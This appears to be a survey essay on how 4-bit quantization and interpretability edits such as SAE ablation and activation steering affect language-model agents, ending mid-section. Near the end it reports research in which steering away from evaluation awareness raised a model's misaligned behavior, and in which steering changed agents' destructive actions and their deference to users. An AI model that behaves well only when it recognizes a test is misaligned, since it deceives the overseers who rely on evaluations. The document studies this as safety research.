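Quantizing a language-model agent to 4 bits can double the share of its tool calls that go wrong while barely changing its benchmark score. Jang and colleagues found one clear case of this among the ten they tested. In other experiments, the scores do fall. *SteerDistill* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports average losses of about seven points in three agents with 4-bit weights. The most likely reasons for the disagreement are the quantization method and how easily an agent can undo its mistakes.

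### Ten cases on one benchmark

In $\tau^2$-bench, the benchmark that Jang and colleagues used, an agent helps a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change records. In the retail tasks, only the agent has tools. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode, and the agent has to ask the customer to use them. Retail and telecom have 114 tasks each. A rollout ends when the customer closes the conversation, when the agent has failed ten tool calls, or after 300 steps. It counts as a success if the final state of the database is right and the task's other checks pass.

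Jang and colleagues ran every task four times, for a total of 456 rollouts for each combination of model, domain and precision. The simulated customer always ran on the same 16-bit model, so only the agent's precision changed. They also counted the most common kind of failed call in each domain. In telecom, it was a call to a tool not on the agent's list. In retail, it was a call that referred to a record that does not exist, for example by giving a wrong customer number.

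| Domain and model | Score, 16 bits | Score, 4 bits | Calls with this error, 16 bits | Calls with this error, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Gemma-4-31B | 47.5% | 52.1% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Retail, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 51.8% | 47.6% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Retail, Qwen-3.6-27B | 53.3% | 54.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Retail, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 59.9% | 60.4% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Telecom, Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
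| Telecom, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Telecom, Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Telecom, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Telecom, Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Telecom, Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

None of the ten score changes is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five are improvements. The error rate rose significantly in two cases. It stayed close to 1% for Qwen-3.5-27B but roughly doubled for Gemma-4-31B in telecom. At 8 bits, no error rate changed significantly.

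The 4-bit Gemma agent made the same kind of error as the 16-bit agent, but more often. Nearly all the erroneous calls named real tools that belonged to the customer, so the agent was trying to do something it should have asked the customer to do. The 16-bit agent made 649 such calls and the 4-bit agent made 1,646, only three of which named a tool that the 16-bit agent had never tried to use. This fits the explanation that quantization changes decisions that were already nearly tied. But a high error rate at 16 bits does not guarantee a large increase after quantization, since Gemma-4-26B-A4B started from almost the same rate and hardly changed.

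### How the error budget hides the damage

A call to a missing tool does no harm in itself. The environment returns an error message, nothing in the database changes, and the agent can still ask the customer to run the test. The call takes a little time and uses up one of the ten failures that $\tau^2$-bench allows (the error budget).

With 4-bit compression, Gemma-4-31B's failed calls in telecom rose from 1.45 to 3.64 per rollout, and the number of rollouts with five or more failed calls rose from 51 to 173. Most of these rollouts still stayed within the budget, but the number that exhausted it rose from 5 to 46, and all 46 failed. Yet the 4-bit agent had only six fewer successes, so it would probably have failed many of those 46 rollouts anyway.

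Jang and colleagues computed $S(K)$, the share of rollouts that succeeded with at most $K$ failed calls, to see how the agents would do in an environment that tolerates fewer errors. The 16-bit agent leads the 4-bit agent by 1.3 points at $K=10$, 7.5 at $K=5$, and 16.7 at $K=2$. Lowering the limit from ten failed calls to two reduces the 16-bit agent's success rate by about 10 points, to roughly 57%, and the 4-bit agent's by about 25 points, to roughly 40%.

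These figures are projected from existing logs, and nobody has rerun the agents with a smaller budget. The projection should be close if the budget only determines when a rollout stops, because the agent's behavior before its third error then doesn't depend on the limit. It is less reliable for an agent that knows it is allowed only two errors, since that agent might act more carefully.

The positive result also rests on a single case. The gap widened by 15.4 points for Gemma-4-31B in telecom and by no more than 0.2 points in any of the other nine cases. Those nine show that the method doesn't find hidden damage where quantization added few errors, and the Gemma case is the only evidence that it finds damage where quantization added many. Even with many added errors, a wider gap was not guaranteed, because the extra errors could all have fallen in rollouts that failed anyway.

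A repair experiment gives some further support. A program checked each tool call before it reached the environment. If the call was invalid, the agent got an error message and up to three attempts to correct it. The 4-bit Gemma agent's score rose from 65.4% to 71.3%, the only significant change among 15 combinations of model and precision. But the 16-bit version's score also rose, by 2.2 points, and the difference between the two gains is well within the noise. The checker also kept invalid calls from counting against the budget, so the gain may come partly from a larger effective budget rather than from better decisions.

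### Does the damage build up over a run?

Jang and colleagues point out that "longer" can refer to three quantities in the claim that longer tasks suffer more from quantization. The first is the number of decisions a task requires, since more decisions give the agent more chances to go wrong. The second is the size of the error budget, which hides damage by letting a rollout continue. The third is the actual length of the rollout, which is partly a result of errors because recovering from them takes extra turns. The 4-bit Gemma agent made 9.4 calls per rollout, compared with 7.3 at 16 bits.

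The evidence that task length matters is weak. Telecom rollouts are longer than retail ones, with a median of about 16 agent turns compared with 11, and only telecom showed clear damage. But retail customers have no tools for the agent to misuse, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the kinds of mistakes the agent can make.

At every stage of the rollout, the 4-bit agent called missing tools at between 1.3 and 2.0 times the 16-bit agent's rate, and the gap did not widen as the rollout went on. Both agents made these errors rarely in the opening turns, most often in the middle and less often again toward the end. This pattern suggests that quantization adds a similar risk to each decision. It counts against two other explanations, that early errors make later ones more likely and that quantized models lose track of their instructions as the transcript grows,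 because in either case the gap should have widened.

Two things weaken this evidence. Rollouts that exhaust the budget stop early, so fewer of the worst rollouts are included in the late turns, although only 46 of 456 ended this way. An average over turns can also miss short bursts of errors. In one telecom rollout, the 4-bit agent called the customer's SIM-card tool, got an error message, and repeated the identical call nine times until the rollout ended. This resembles OpenVLA's stalls, in which each failed action makes the model likely to repeat it. Jang and colleagues do not report how common such loops were or whether quantization made them more frequent.

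In another of their examples, a loop ended a rollout that had been making progress. A customer abroad could not send picture messages, and both versions of the agent worked out that the phone was on a slow 2G network. The 16-bit agent asked the customer to run the tests and solved the problem. The 4-bit agent got the customer to change the network setting, which did not fix the messages, and then kept calling the customer's tools itself until it used up its budget.

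### Do quantized agents recover as well?

According to Jang and colleagues, quantization caused more failures but did not weaken recovery, because the recovery rate after a failed call was 55% at both precisions. But the two rates come from different sets of rollouts. Quantization raised the error rate by about the same amount on every task, including those where the 16-bit agent rarely made errors. If errors on those tasks are easier to recover from, the 4-bit agent could have the same overall recovery rate and still recover less often on any given task.

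*Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) tested recovery directly by making one necessary tool call fail and letting the same call succeed later. The test compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 20 order-management tasks with five different prompts. On tasks that both versions could complete when no failure was introduced, the 8-bit Llama scored 0 to 20 points higher than the 4-bit Llama, depending on the prompt. The 8-bit Qwen scored 50 points lower than the 4-bit Qwen with one prompt and 35 points higher with another.

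The way of scoring mattered as much as the prompt. For Llama with one of the prompts, the same logs support four different conclusions:

| Tasks and scoring rule | 8-bit success minus 4-bit success |
|---|---|
| Each version on the tasks it could do without a fault | −17.5 points |
| Only tasks that both versions could do without a fault | 0 |
| All 20 tasks, counting those it couldn't do without a fault as failures | +28.3 |
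| All 20 tasks, also requiring exactly the right output format | −15.0 |

The 4-bit version looks better in the first row because it could do only 10 of the tasks without a fault, compared with 19 for the 8-bit version. The last row reverses the third because the 8-bit version often submitted an expression such as "200.0 * 0.5" instead of the result. Hu tested too few tasks to establish which precision recovers better, but the results show that equal recovery rates for one model and one prompt may not carry over to others.

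A coding experiment may be another example of a feedback loop hiding damage. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave agents competition problems and a tool for running Python programs. Out of 345 attempts at 16 bits, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running some. With 4-bit AWQ, it solved none without the tool and 25 with it. The totals, 27 and 25, don't show this change in how the agent worked.

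Quantization may have made the 4-bit agent more likely to call the tool even when its program was already correct, so this need not mean that its first programs were worse. Devstral, another coding model, changed in the opposite direction under GPTQ, with its share of problems with a valid tool call falling from 8.7% to 1.2%. Mehboob and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in any of their four models.

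### Losses that the scores do show

Cui and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on five benchmarks: $\tau^2$-bench, function calling, online shopping, household tasks in a text game, and answering questions by searching. They first trained each 16-bit model on similar tasks with reinforcement learning, then quantized its weights to 4 bits with GPTQ.

| Model | Average score, 16 bits | Average score, 4 bits | $\tau^2$-bench, 16 bits | $\tau^2$-bench, 4 bits |
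|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 46.4 | 32.6 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.7 | 54.2 | 62.8 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 65.1 | 57.7 | 61.5 | 54.4 |

Every model lost ground on every benchmark, by 5.8 to 9.3 points. At 2 bits, the average for Qwen3-8B fell to 18.9.

To find where a failed rollout went wrong, they compared it with a successful rollout of the 16-bit agent from the same starting point. They matched the two by the state of the environment, so two commands that leave the same files in the same places count as equivalent even if their wording differs. The first divergence is the first turn at which the environment changes differently in the two rollouts. This method avoids counting harmless differences as errors, as top-choice agreement does.

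Cui and colleagues used these comparisons to choose which turns to correct when retraining the quantized agent. On the function-calling benchmark, the retrained Qwen3-8B scored 46.8 when they corrected the turn where the environment first diverged, 45.0 when they corrected the turn where the action first differed, and 43.5 when they corrected a random turn.

They then restored the transcript and the environment to just before a divergence and gave the quantized agent four more tries. At least one try was correct at only 9.6% of these turns. When the 16-bit model explained in writing what the agent had overlooked, the figure rose to 82.3%. The quantized agent could therefore usually carry out the right action but seldom found it by itself.

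The 9.6% doesn't measure the effect of quantization alone. The researchers selected turns where the agent had already failed, and they don't report how often the 16-bit agent would have succeeded after first failing at those turns. They ran their evaluations on this benchmark with almost no randomness, so if the retries used the same setting, the four attempts would have been nearly identical. The 16-bit model's explanations also had an advantage, because the model could see a successful rollout and revise its advice after each failed attempt.

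Still, the low rate makes sense given the kind of mistake. In one case, a user asked to remove a company from a list of stocks without naming it. The GPTQ version removed Nvidia before the user had answered, then removed the right company too, leaving the list empty. In another, it wrote two requested texts into the wrong files. Neither mistake produced an error message, so nothing prompted the agent to reconsider. By contrast, a call to a missing tool in $\tau^2$-bench produces an error immediately and changes nothing.

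The method named in the paper's title trains the quantized agent to respond without the explanations as it did with them. This raised Qwen3-8B's average at 4 bits to 53.2, almost the 16-bit score. Two simpler methods in the comparison bear on the earlier discussion of DAgger. Training on the quantized agent's own rollouts gave 50.4, and training on fixed data gave 48.5. Training on rollouts was ahead by about two points in all three models at 4 bits, as we would expect if fixed data miss situations the agent gets itself into. At 2 bits it was ahead by only 0.2 points, and the two methods differ in more than their data.

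### Longer runs and abandoned answers

Even successful rollouts became longer after quantization. On $\tau^2$-bench, they averaged 11.4 steps and 3,900 output tokens for the 16-bit Qwen3-8B, and 13.8 steps and 5,200 tokens for the GPTQ version. These averages probably understate the difference on the same tasks, since the weaker agent's successes are likely to include fewer hard tasks. Extra steps can mean the agent is repairing its mistakes, but they can also make it fail.

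Reasoning models show the second possibility. These models write a long chain of thought before answering, and each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) quantized a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 3 bits with AWQ. On 500 math problems, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average chain of thought grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

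In many of the new errors, the model reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. With help from another language model, the researchers counted 19 such cases among the 16-bit model's 72 errors and 139 among the quantized model's 265. Quantization made an existing kind of error much more frequent, much as it did with Gemma's calls to the customer's tools.

Lotfi and colleagues also had token probabilities, which the $\tau^2$-bench logs lacked. They ran both versions on identical text and measured the KL divergence at every token. The divergence rose with the original's uncertainty about the next token (rank correlation 0.92). Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" had some of the highest average divergences, and mathematical symbols had some of the lowest. A small shift in probability at one of the uncertain points can start a new line of reasoning thousands of tokens long,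 which a comparison on identical text would not reveal.

To test this explanation, they applied a penalty that made 50 such words slightly less likely. At 3 bits, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2% and abandoned answers fell from 139 to 58. The penalty also shortened the original model's reasoning. With 4-bit weights, accuracy and reasoning length stayed close to the original's even without a penalty, so these results give no reason to expect a seven-point loss at 4 bits.

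### Why the two studies disagree

The conflict is smaller than it first appears. For the Gemma agent whose error rate doubled, Jang and colleagues could show only that the true change in score was probably less than 7.5 points in either direction. In three of the other Gemma cases, they couldn't show even that. Losses of five or six points could have gone unnoticed in these Gemma cases, but are much less plausible for the Qwen agents, most of which scored above 96% in telecom at both precisions.

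The agents that lost seven points were mostly smaller models, but size alone explains little of the loss. Cui and colleagues found almost the same loss at 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, while Qwen-3.5-9B showed no loss on $\tau^2$-bench. In the coding experiment, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had the largest drop, about three points. Size may matter more at lower precision. Averaged over five reasoning benchmarks, 3-bit AWQ lowered the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by almost 20 points and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family by only four.

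The losses don't depend on reinforcement learning, which could have given the agents skills that quantization easily disrupts. Cui and colleagues repeated part of their experiment without that training. Under the quantization method that trains on fixed data, the agent lost 5.7 points on $\tau^2$-bench, compared with 4.3 points when it had been trained with reinforcement learning first. They don't report GPTQ's result for this test.

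**Quantization method.** The $\tau^2$-bench study used AWQ and the other study used GPTQ. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods on a set of tests called ACBench. On multi-step planning, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.69 at 16 bits, 0.69 with AWQ and 0.36 with GPTQ. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.72, 0.71 and 0.69. Because the score fell sharply only in the smaller model, the cause may be a faulty conversion rather than GPTQ in general. In the coding experiment, the two methods gave similar results. The details of a conversion can therefore matter more than the choice of method, as the conflicting GPTQ results for $\pi_{0.5}$ also suggest.

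Dong and colleagues report that 4-bit quantization lowers performance by 1% to 3% on planning and tool use but by 10% to 15% on more realistic tasks, which include games, simulated science experiments and multi-step tool use. That gap would fit the idea that damage appears only when an agent has to act over many turns, but the detailed results are less clear. Averaged over the five realistic tasks, Qwen2.5-7B made 26.5% progress at 16 bits, 24.0% with GPTQ and 26.6% with AWQ. Results on individual tasks moved by about ten points in both directions, and some tests had as few as 20 cases.

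A strict benchmark does not always reveal a loss at 4 bits. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on tool use in Polish. One unparseable step failed the whole task, even if the agent recovered. None of the models declined steadily from 8 to 3 bits, but all three collapsed at 2 bits, the best of them falling from 72% to 4%. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the decline seemed to begin between 4 and 3 bits because the scoring program had marked correctly rounded answers as wrong.

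The two main studies are most comparable on $\tau^2$-bench, where Gemma 4 12B lost 7.1 points with GPTQ and Gemma-4-31B lost 1.3 in telecom with AWQ. The studies used different models to simulate customers, and Cui and colleagues do not report how many failed calls their agents made or how many rollouts exhausted the error budget. Quantizing one model with both methods and running both versions under the same budget would show how much of the difference comes from the method. Sorting the mistakes into rejected calls and silent changes to the database would show how much depends on whether the agent can undo them.

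## What is known about interpretability edits inside language-model agents?

Researchers have steered language-model agents through short rollouts and removed features from an agent's memory system, but no published study seems to have run an agent through long tasks on a full replacement model. Language-model agents therefore have no results comparable to the hooked success rates that Jin and colleagues measured on robots. Most substitution tests measure only effects on the next token, and the main steering tests count particular actions and give little evidence about whether agents finish their tasks.

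### Checking a replacement model one token at a time

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* contains a typical per-step check. It studies an agent that keeps notes between conversations using three kinds of language-model call. The first extracts facts from a conversation, the second decides whether to add, update, delete or ignore each fact, and the third answers questions from the stored facts. To see which features each call uses, the researchers replaced the MLPs of four Qwen-3 models with transcoders. They compared the replacement models with the originals on 50 prompts for each kind of call. Every prompt ended just before the first meaningful word of the reply, such as "UPDATE", and the comparison covered only the next token.

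The top choice matched on 148 of 150 prompts (98.7%) for two of the models and on 146 (97.3%) for the other two. The average KL divergence was between 0.0004 and 0.0026.

These figures support claims about which features influence that one word on prompts of this kind, although matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms. They are much weaker evidence about whole replies. With two mismatches in 150 prompts, the true mismatch rate could be almost 5%, and a reply can contain dozens of tokens. At a divergence of 0.0026 per token, Pinsker's inequality puts no limit on the change in any outcome after about 770 tokens, even if later tokens are no harder to match. The second and third calls also read notes written by earlier calls, and a replacement model might write different notes.

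It is also unclear how much the check tests the transcoders. The researchers traced features in a version of the replacement model that includes error terms, and they don't say whether they left these terms out of the comparison.

### Removing features from a working agent

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports a controlled ablation on single predictions. The researchers zeroed selected SAE features at the last token of the prompt with a residual-preserving edit. As a control, they removed the same number of random features that were active about as often and as strongly, and repeated this 20 times. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy by 4 to 82 percentage points in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type.

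The agent-memory study ran a similar test on single tokens and then removed features in the complete agent. The first results column below shows how much removing ten features affected the first word of an extracted fact, beyond the effect of removing random features. The other columns show how many facts the whole agent retained and how many of 500 questions it answered correctly.

| Model | Effect on one token's probability | Facts recalled, intact → removed | Questions answered, intact → removed |
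|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.4 points | 54.0% → 53.6% | 34.0% → 33.6% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 69.7 points | 83.8% → 79.4% | 56.2% → 53.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 22.4 points | 90.0% → 24.0% | 57.4% → 42.8% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 35.1 points | 92.2% → 96.8% | 58.6% → 59.8% |

The model with by far the largest single-token effect lost only four points of recall, and the 14B model recalled more facts than before. The two tests did not remove exactly the same features. In the complete agent, the researchers chose enough features from the extraction and answering calls to cover 80% of the measured influence. A single token may also be a poor guide because a model that can't begin a fact with one word may begin it with another, and the agent retrieves its notes by meaning.

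Amplifying the features had equally erratic effects. In the 4B model, recall fell to 21.8% when the researchers multiplied the features by five but was 86.6% when they multiplied them by ten. Only the 8B model improved consistently, by two to three points. Editing random features changed both scores by less than a point, so general disruption doesn't explain the large effects.

This is a partly closed loop. Early mistakes stay in the agent's notes and can make later answers wrong, but the conversations are fixed, so the agent's actions don't affect what the user says next.

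The researchers also used ablation to identify which call caused a wrong answer. For each of 193 wrong answers from the 8B agent, they reran only the final call, removing each call's features in turn, and blamed the call whose features affected the answer most. This matched the reference labels in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the agent's log. The difference is about six cases, which could easily be due to chance. The labels also came partly from another language model.

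### Substitution in a network with a persistent state

In some newer models, many layers have no key-value cache and instead keep a matrix of fixed size, the recurrent state, which each new token updates. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, a design used in Qwen 3.5 models, the update is

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

The last term is the token's "write". The gate $\alpha_t$ makes older content fade, and the factor in parentheses clears part of the state for the new write. If an edit changes one write, and the layer's later inputs stay the same, the resulting change in the state evolves as

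$$\delta S_{t+1} = \alpha_{t+1}\,(I - \beta_{t+1} k_{t+1} k_{t+1}^{\top})\,\delta S_t.$$

With no other losses, about 37% of the change would remain after 100 tokens at a gate of 0.99, and about 90% at a gate of 0.999. This formula doesn't account for the fact that an edit inside an agent can also change the next token, after which every later write may differ.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trained SAEs whose features have the same shape as a single write. At 4,851 positions in recorded text, Young replaced one write in a layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B with the most active SAE feature and measured the KL divergence at the model's output. Replacing the write this way gave a lower divergence than deleting it in 92.4% of cases. Inserting a random feature was usually worse than deleting the write.

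However, doing better than deletion is a weak test. In two of the three layers, the median divergence with the SAE feature was still more than 70% of the divergence with deletion (2.07 compared with 2.82, and 1.82 compared with 2.58). In the third layer, it was 37%.

In a 4B model, the SAE feature beat deletion 48% of the time, no better than chance, even though the SAE's reconstruction error was lower than in the small model. The two errors may be on different scales, but Young concludes that reconstructing the state is a different goal from reproducing the effect of a write, and that training should target that effect directly.

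Each of these tests replaced one write. A broader test replaced writes in all 16 heads of one layer and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 0.76%. Young also let edited models generate text, for 20 tokens in one experiment and 400 in another, but those edits steered the models. In the longer experiment, amplifying features that are active at sentence boundaries reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per reply. None of the experiments tested a model that keeps running on substituted writes and reads its own output.

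### Five traits and one change in behavior

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered an agent over several turns. The agent ran on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Yap wanted to control five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (here, a willingness to take bold approaches) and deference.

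For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts that should bring out a lot or a little of it and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart from the active SAE features. The SAE's decoder then turned the classifier's weights $w$ into a direction in the model's own activations, which Yap added at one layer with strength $\alpha$:

$$v = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} w, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Like a residual-preserving edit, this doesn't test how well the SAE reconstructs activations.

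The agent could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap tested each of 50 scenarios without steering and under 35 steering conditions, for 1,800 rollouts of up to five turns each. The tool replies were prepared in advance.

| Condition | Questions to the user per rollout | Other tool calls per rollout | Rollouts with no tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
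| Autonomy, $\alpha=2$ | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy, $\alpha=5$ | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tool use, $\alpha=3$ | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |
| Deference, $\alpha=2$, prompt only | 0.28 | 1.46 | 46% |
| Autonomy, $\alpha=2$, generated tokens only | 0.74 | 0.32 | 38% |

Steering toward autonomy clearly made the agent act more by itself, increasing other tool calls by 1.01 standard deviations (95% interval 0.60 to 1.43). But steering along each of the five directions, including deference, reduced the number of questions the agent asked the user. Steering toward persistence shortened the rollouts, although Yap measured persistence by rollout length.

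Yap concludes that the model makes one main decision, whether to ask or to act, and that all five directions influence it. The directions were nearly at right angles to one another, so they are not copies of the same vector.

The scoring explains part of the pattern. A rollout counted as autonomous if the agent asked the user no questions and as deferential otherwise, so the two scores always moved in opposite directions, and an agent that did nothing got a perfect score for autonomy. This flaw matters most for persistence and risk calibration, where steering mostly stopped the agent from asking questions without leading it to do much else.

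General disruption could explain some of the rest. Yap compared the steered agents only with the unsteered one, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering equally strongly in a random direction would also stop the questions. Disruption is a less convincing explanation for what the agents did instead of asking. With the autonomy direction, 48% of tool calls ran code, which the unsteered agent never did. With the tool-use direction, 88% of tool calls were web searches.

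Yap also compares risk calibration with tool use, because the classifiers for these traits were almost equally accurate and used the same layer. Yap reports that the tool-use direction made the agent act more and the risk direction did not, and concludes that a direction can predict a behavior without causing it. This is plausible but weakly supported. At the same strength, the tool-use direction increased tool calls by 0.62 standard deviations and the risk direction by 0.26, and with 50 scenarios that difference could be chance.

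Steering only the tokens that the agent generated had no detectable effect. Yap suggests that the model makes its decision while processing the prompt and carries it forward in its recurrent state. An ordinary attention cache could also carry the decision forward, and Yap didn't test a model without recurrent layers. Either way, an experiment that edited only generated tokens would have missed the strongest effect in the study.

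These rollouts measure what the agent tried to do. Yap doesn't report how many tasks the agent completed, so more tool calls could mean more progress or more useless activity.

### From the first decision to the whole conversation

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does measure success. It tested whether steering helps an agent decide when to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline because no suitable tool exists. One set of tests scored the agent's first decision and then its response to a scripted follow-up that supplied the missing information or tool. Another used 600 conversations in which the agent's calls changed the state of a simulated system.

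| Model and method | First decision correct | Follow-up also correct | Whole conversation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no steering | 32.0% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, written instruction | 40.5% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, main direction of variation | 42.0% | 16.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no steering | 25.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written instruction | 41.0% | 20.8% | 4.7% |
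| Llama-3.1-8B, classifier direction | 25.8% | 1.8% | 7.0% |

On Qwen, steering did slightly better than a written instruction at the first decision but much worse when the follow-up was also scored. On Llama, one steering method hardly changed the first decision or the follow-up but raised the number of successful whole conversations from 18 to 42 out of 600, so anyone judging it by first decisions alone would have rejected it.

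The conversations came from a different dataset, so the last column partly reflects different tasks. Success was also so rare that many differences are too small to interpret. On Gemma-2-9B, the best steering methods, including one that used an SAE feature, raised the rate from three successes in 600 conversations to seven. The study usefully compared steering with written instructions, which shows whether editing activations is necessary at all. But like Yap's study, it did not include a comparison with random directions.

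### Local failures and failures of a whole run

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that current tools explain local mistakes better than failures that develop over a trajectory (a complete run). A missing bracket in a command is a local mistake. If an agent goes to Wikipedia when the user asked for figures from another site, that is a trajectory-level failure, because each command may be correct while the plan is wrong.

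They give three reasons. Standard methods look for a few components or input positions that drive a behavior, but an agent's decision may depend on many. The methods also compare nearly identical inputs, whereas an agent's input changes after every action. Finally, the methods look only inside the model, although the same computation can succeed or fail depending on what a website does. A failure may also become visible long after the step that caused it.

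*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports in full a case study of a web agent that tries to use page elements that don't exist. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ran on live websites for 300 episodes of up to ten actions and received a list of the available actions each time. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Many of these targeted a plausible element, such as a search box, that the page didn't have.

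A linear classifier could often predict these errors before the model had written anything. Given one invalid and one valid action, it ranked the invalid one as riskier 80% of the time. Another classifier was trained at a later position, the start of the element's description. Steering along the direction from that classifier made 85% of invalid actions valid, but it also made 7% of valid actions invalid.

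Aghzal and colleagues scored each action separately and did not measure whether steered agents completed more tasks. The percentages are consistent with a test set containing only 41 invalid actions. If both rates applied to every action, the share of invalid actions would fall from about 33% to 9.5%. But if errors were independent, steering would still have a 52% chance of introducing at least one error into a run of ten otherwise valid actions. These errors matter less if the agent can recover from a rejected click. A repaired action also only has to be on the list of valid actions, so it may be useless for the task.

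The direction also depended on the prompt's format. When the same actions appeared as a numbered list instead of JSON, steering repaired 58% of invalid actions.

The mechanism was harder to find. The best combination of changes to attention heads and MLPs fixed 8.9% of invalid actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Corrupting the list of actions often changed what the agent did, but not reliably. This was because in about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element and could copy it from its history.

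The researchers also tried to create matched pairs of runs by removing the valid action the agent had chosen. Only 38% of these changes produced an invalid action. At the next step, the two runs chose the same action 28% of the time, and their pages shared about half their words. Methods that copy activations from one run into another need the two inputs to correspond, but these inputs stopped corresponding after one step.

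The case study supports the point about changing inputs better than it supports the broader comparison between local and trajectory-level failures. The researchers did not apply the same tools to a simple local mistake by the same agent. Aghzal and colleagues treat invalid actions as trajectory-level failures because the model seems to have adopted a plan that doesn't fit the page, but these actions are also partly local, since a program can detect them immediately by checking the list.

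Their evidence against SAEs is also limited. The features that best separated valid from invalid actions had no clear connection with the error, but the researchers examined only one SAE, at the model's last layer. An SAE trained on agent transcripts or placed at an earlier layer might do better.

### Steering in developers' safety evaluations

Anthropic has used steering to test whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, SAE features related to evaluations became more active during the later training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's researchers steered along those features before release. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% without steering to 8% when the researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness.

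The increase suggests that the unsteered score understated the model's tendency to misbehave, but strong steering might also cause misbehavior by damaging the model's judgment. Steering in random directions as a control and checking that the steered model can still do ordinary tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), reports that steering toward positive-emotion directions increased destructive actions and steering toward negative-emotion directions reduced them. This shows that the directions can influence behavior, but not that they represent emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that the system card does not report emotion directions and SAE features together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. Without both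 measurements on the same episodes, it is hard to tell whether the directions track something like an emotion or the kind of situation the agent is in.

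## What should interpretability tools for agents have to show?

The evidence an interpretability tool needs depends on the claim its users make with it. They can support the claim that a feature made an agent choose "UPDATE" after a particular prompt by editing the feature and comparing next-token probabilities on that prompt. But they need rollouts to support the claim that the agent relies on the feature to keep its notes accurate over a long task.

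### Matching the evidence to the claim

The certificate that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derive is an example of what per-step evidence can support. It is an upper limit on the original model's expected loss on new text, calculated from the version that runs on SAE reconstructions:

$$R(M)\;\le\;R(h)+\epsilon+\Delta\,\eta.$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's loss, $R(h)$ is the edited model's loss when it uses only features that appeared in a calibration set, and $\epsilon$ is the average size of the change in loss that reconstruction causes. The last term is $\eta$, the share of new texts that need a feature outside the calibration set, times $\Delta$, the largest possible difference in loss. Further terms allow for the limited sample.

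Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the certificate informative if the limit is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. With the edit at layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, $R(h)$ and $\epsilon$ alone come to about 26 bits per token, compared with 17.0 for uniform guessing, so the certificate is uninformative there. The limit is lower at later layers. An informative certificate supports the claim that the reconstructions keep much of what the model needs to predict similar text. But the edited model can beat uniform guessing even if the edit changes many of its top choices, and the certificate doesn't cover rollouts.

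| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The edited model still predicts text of this kind well | Loss on held-out text from the same source |
| A feature affects this decision | An edit to the feature on this input, and control edits of equal size |
| The agent works normally on the tool's reconstructions | Rollouts with the reconstruction in place at every step |
| A feature affects how the agent carries out a task | Rollouts with the feature edited, and control edits of equal size |
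| The finding also holds in new conditions | The same rollouts in those conditions |
| The tool computes its outputs as the original does | Tests in which different mechanisms would lead to different behavior |

### Eight tests

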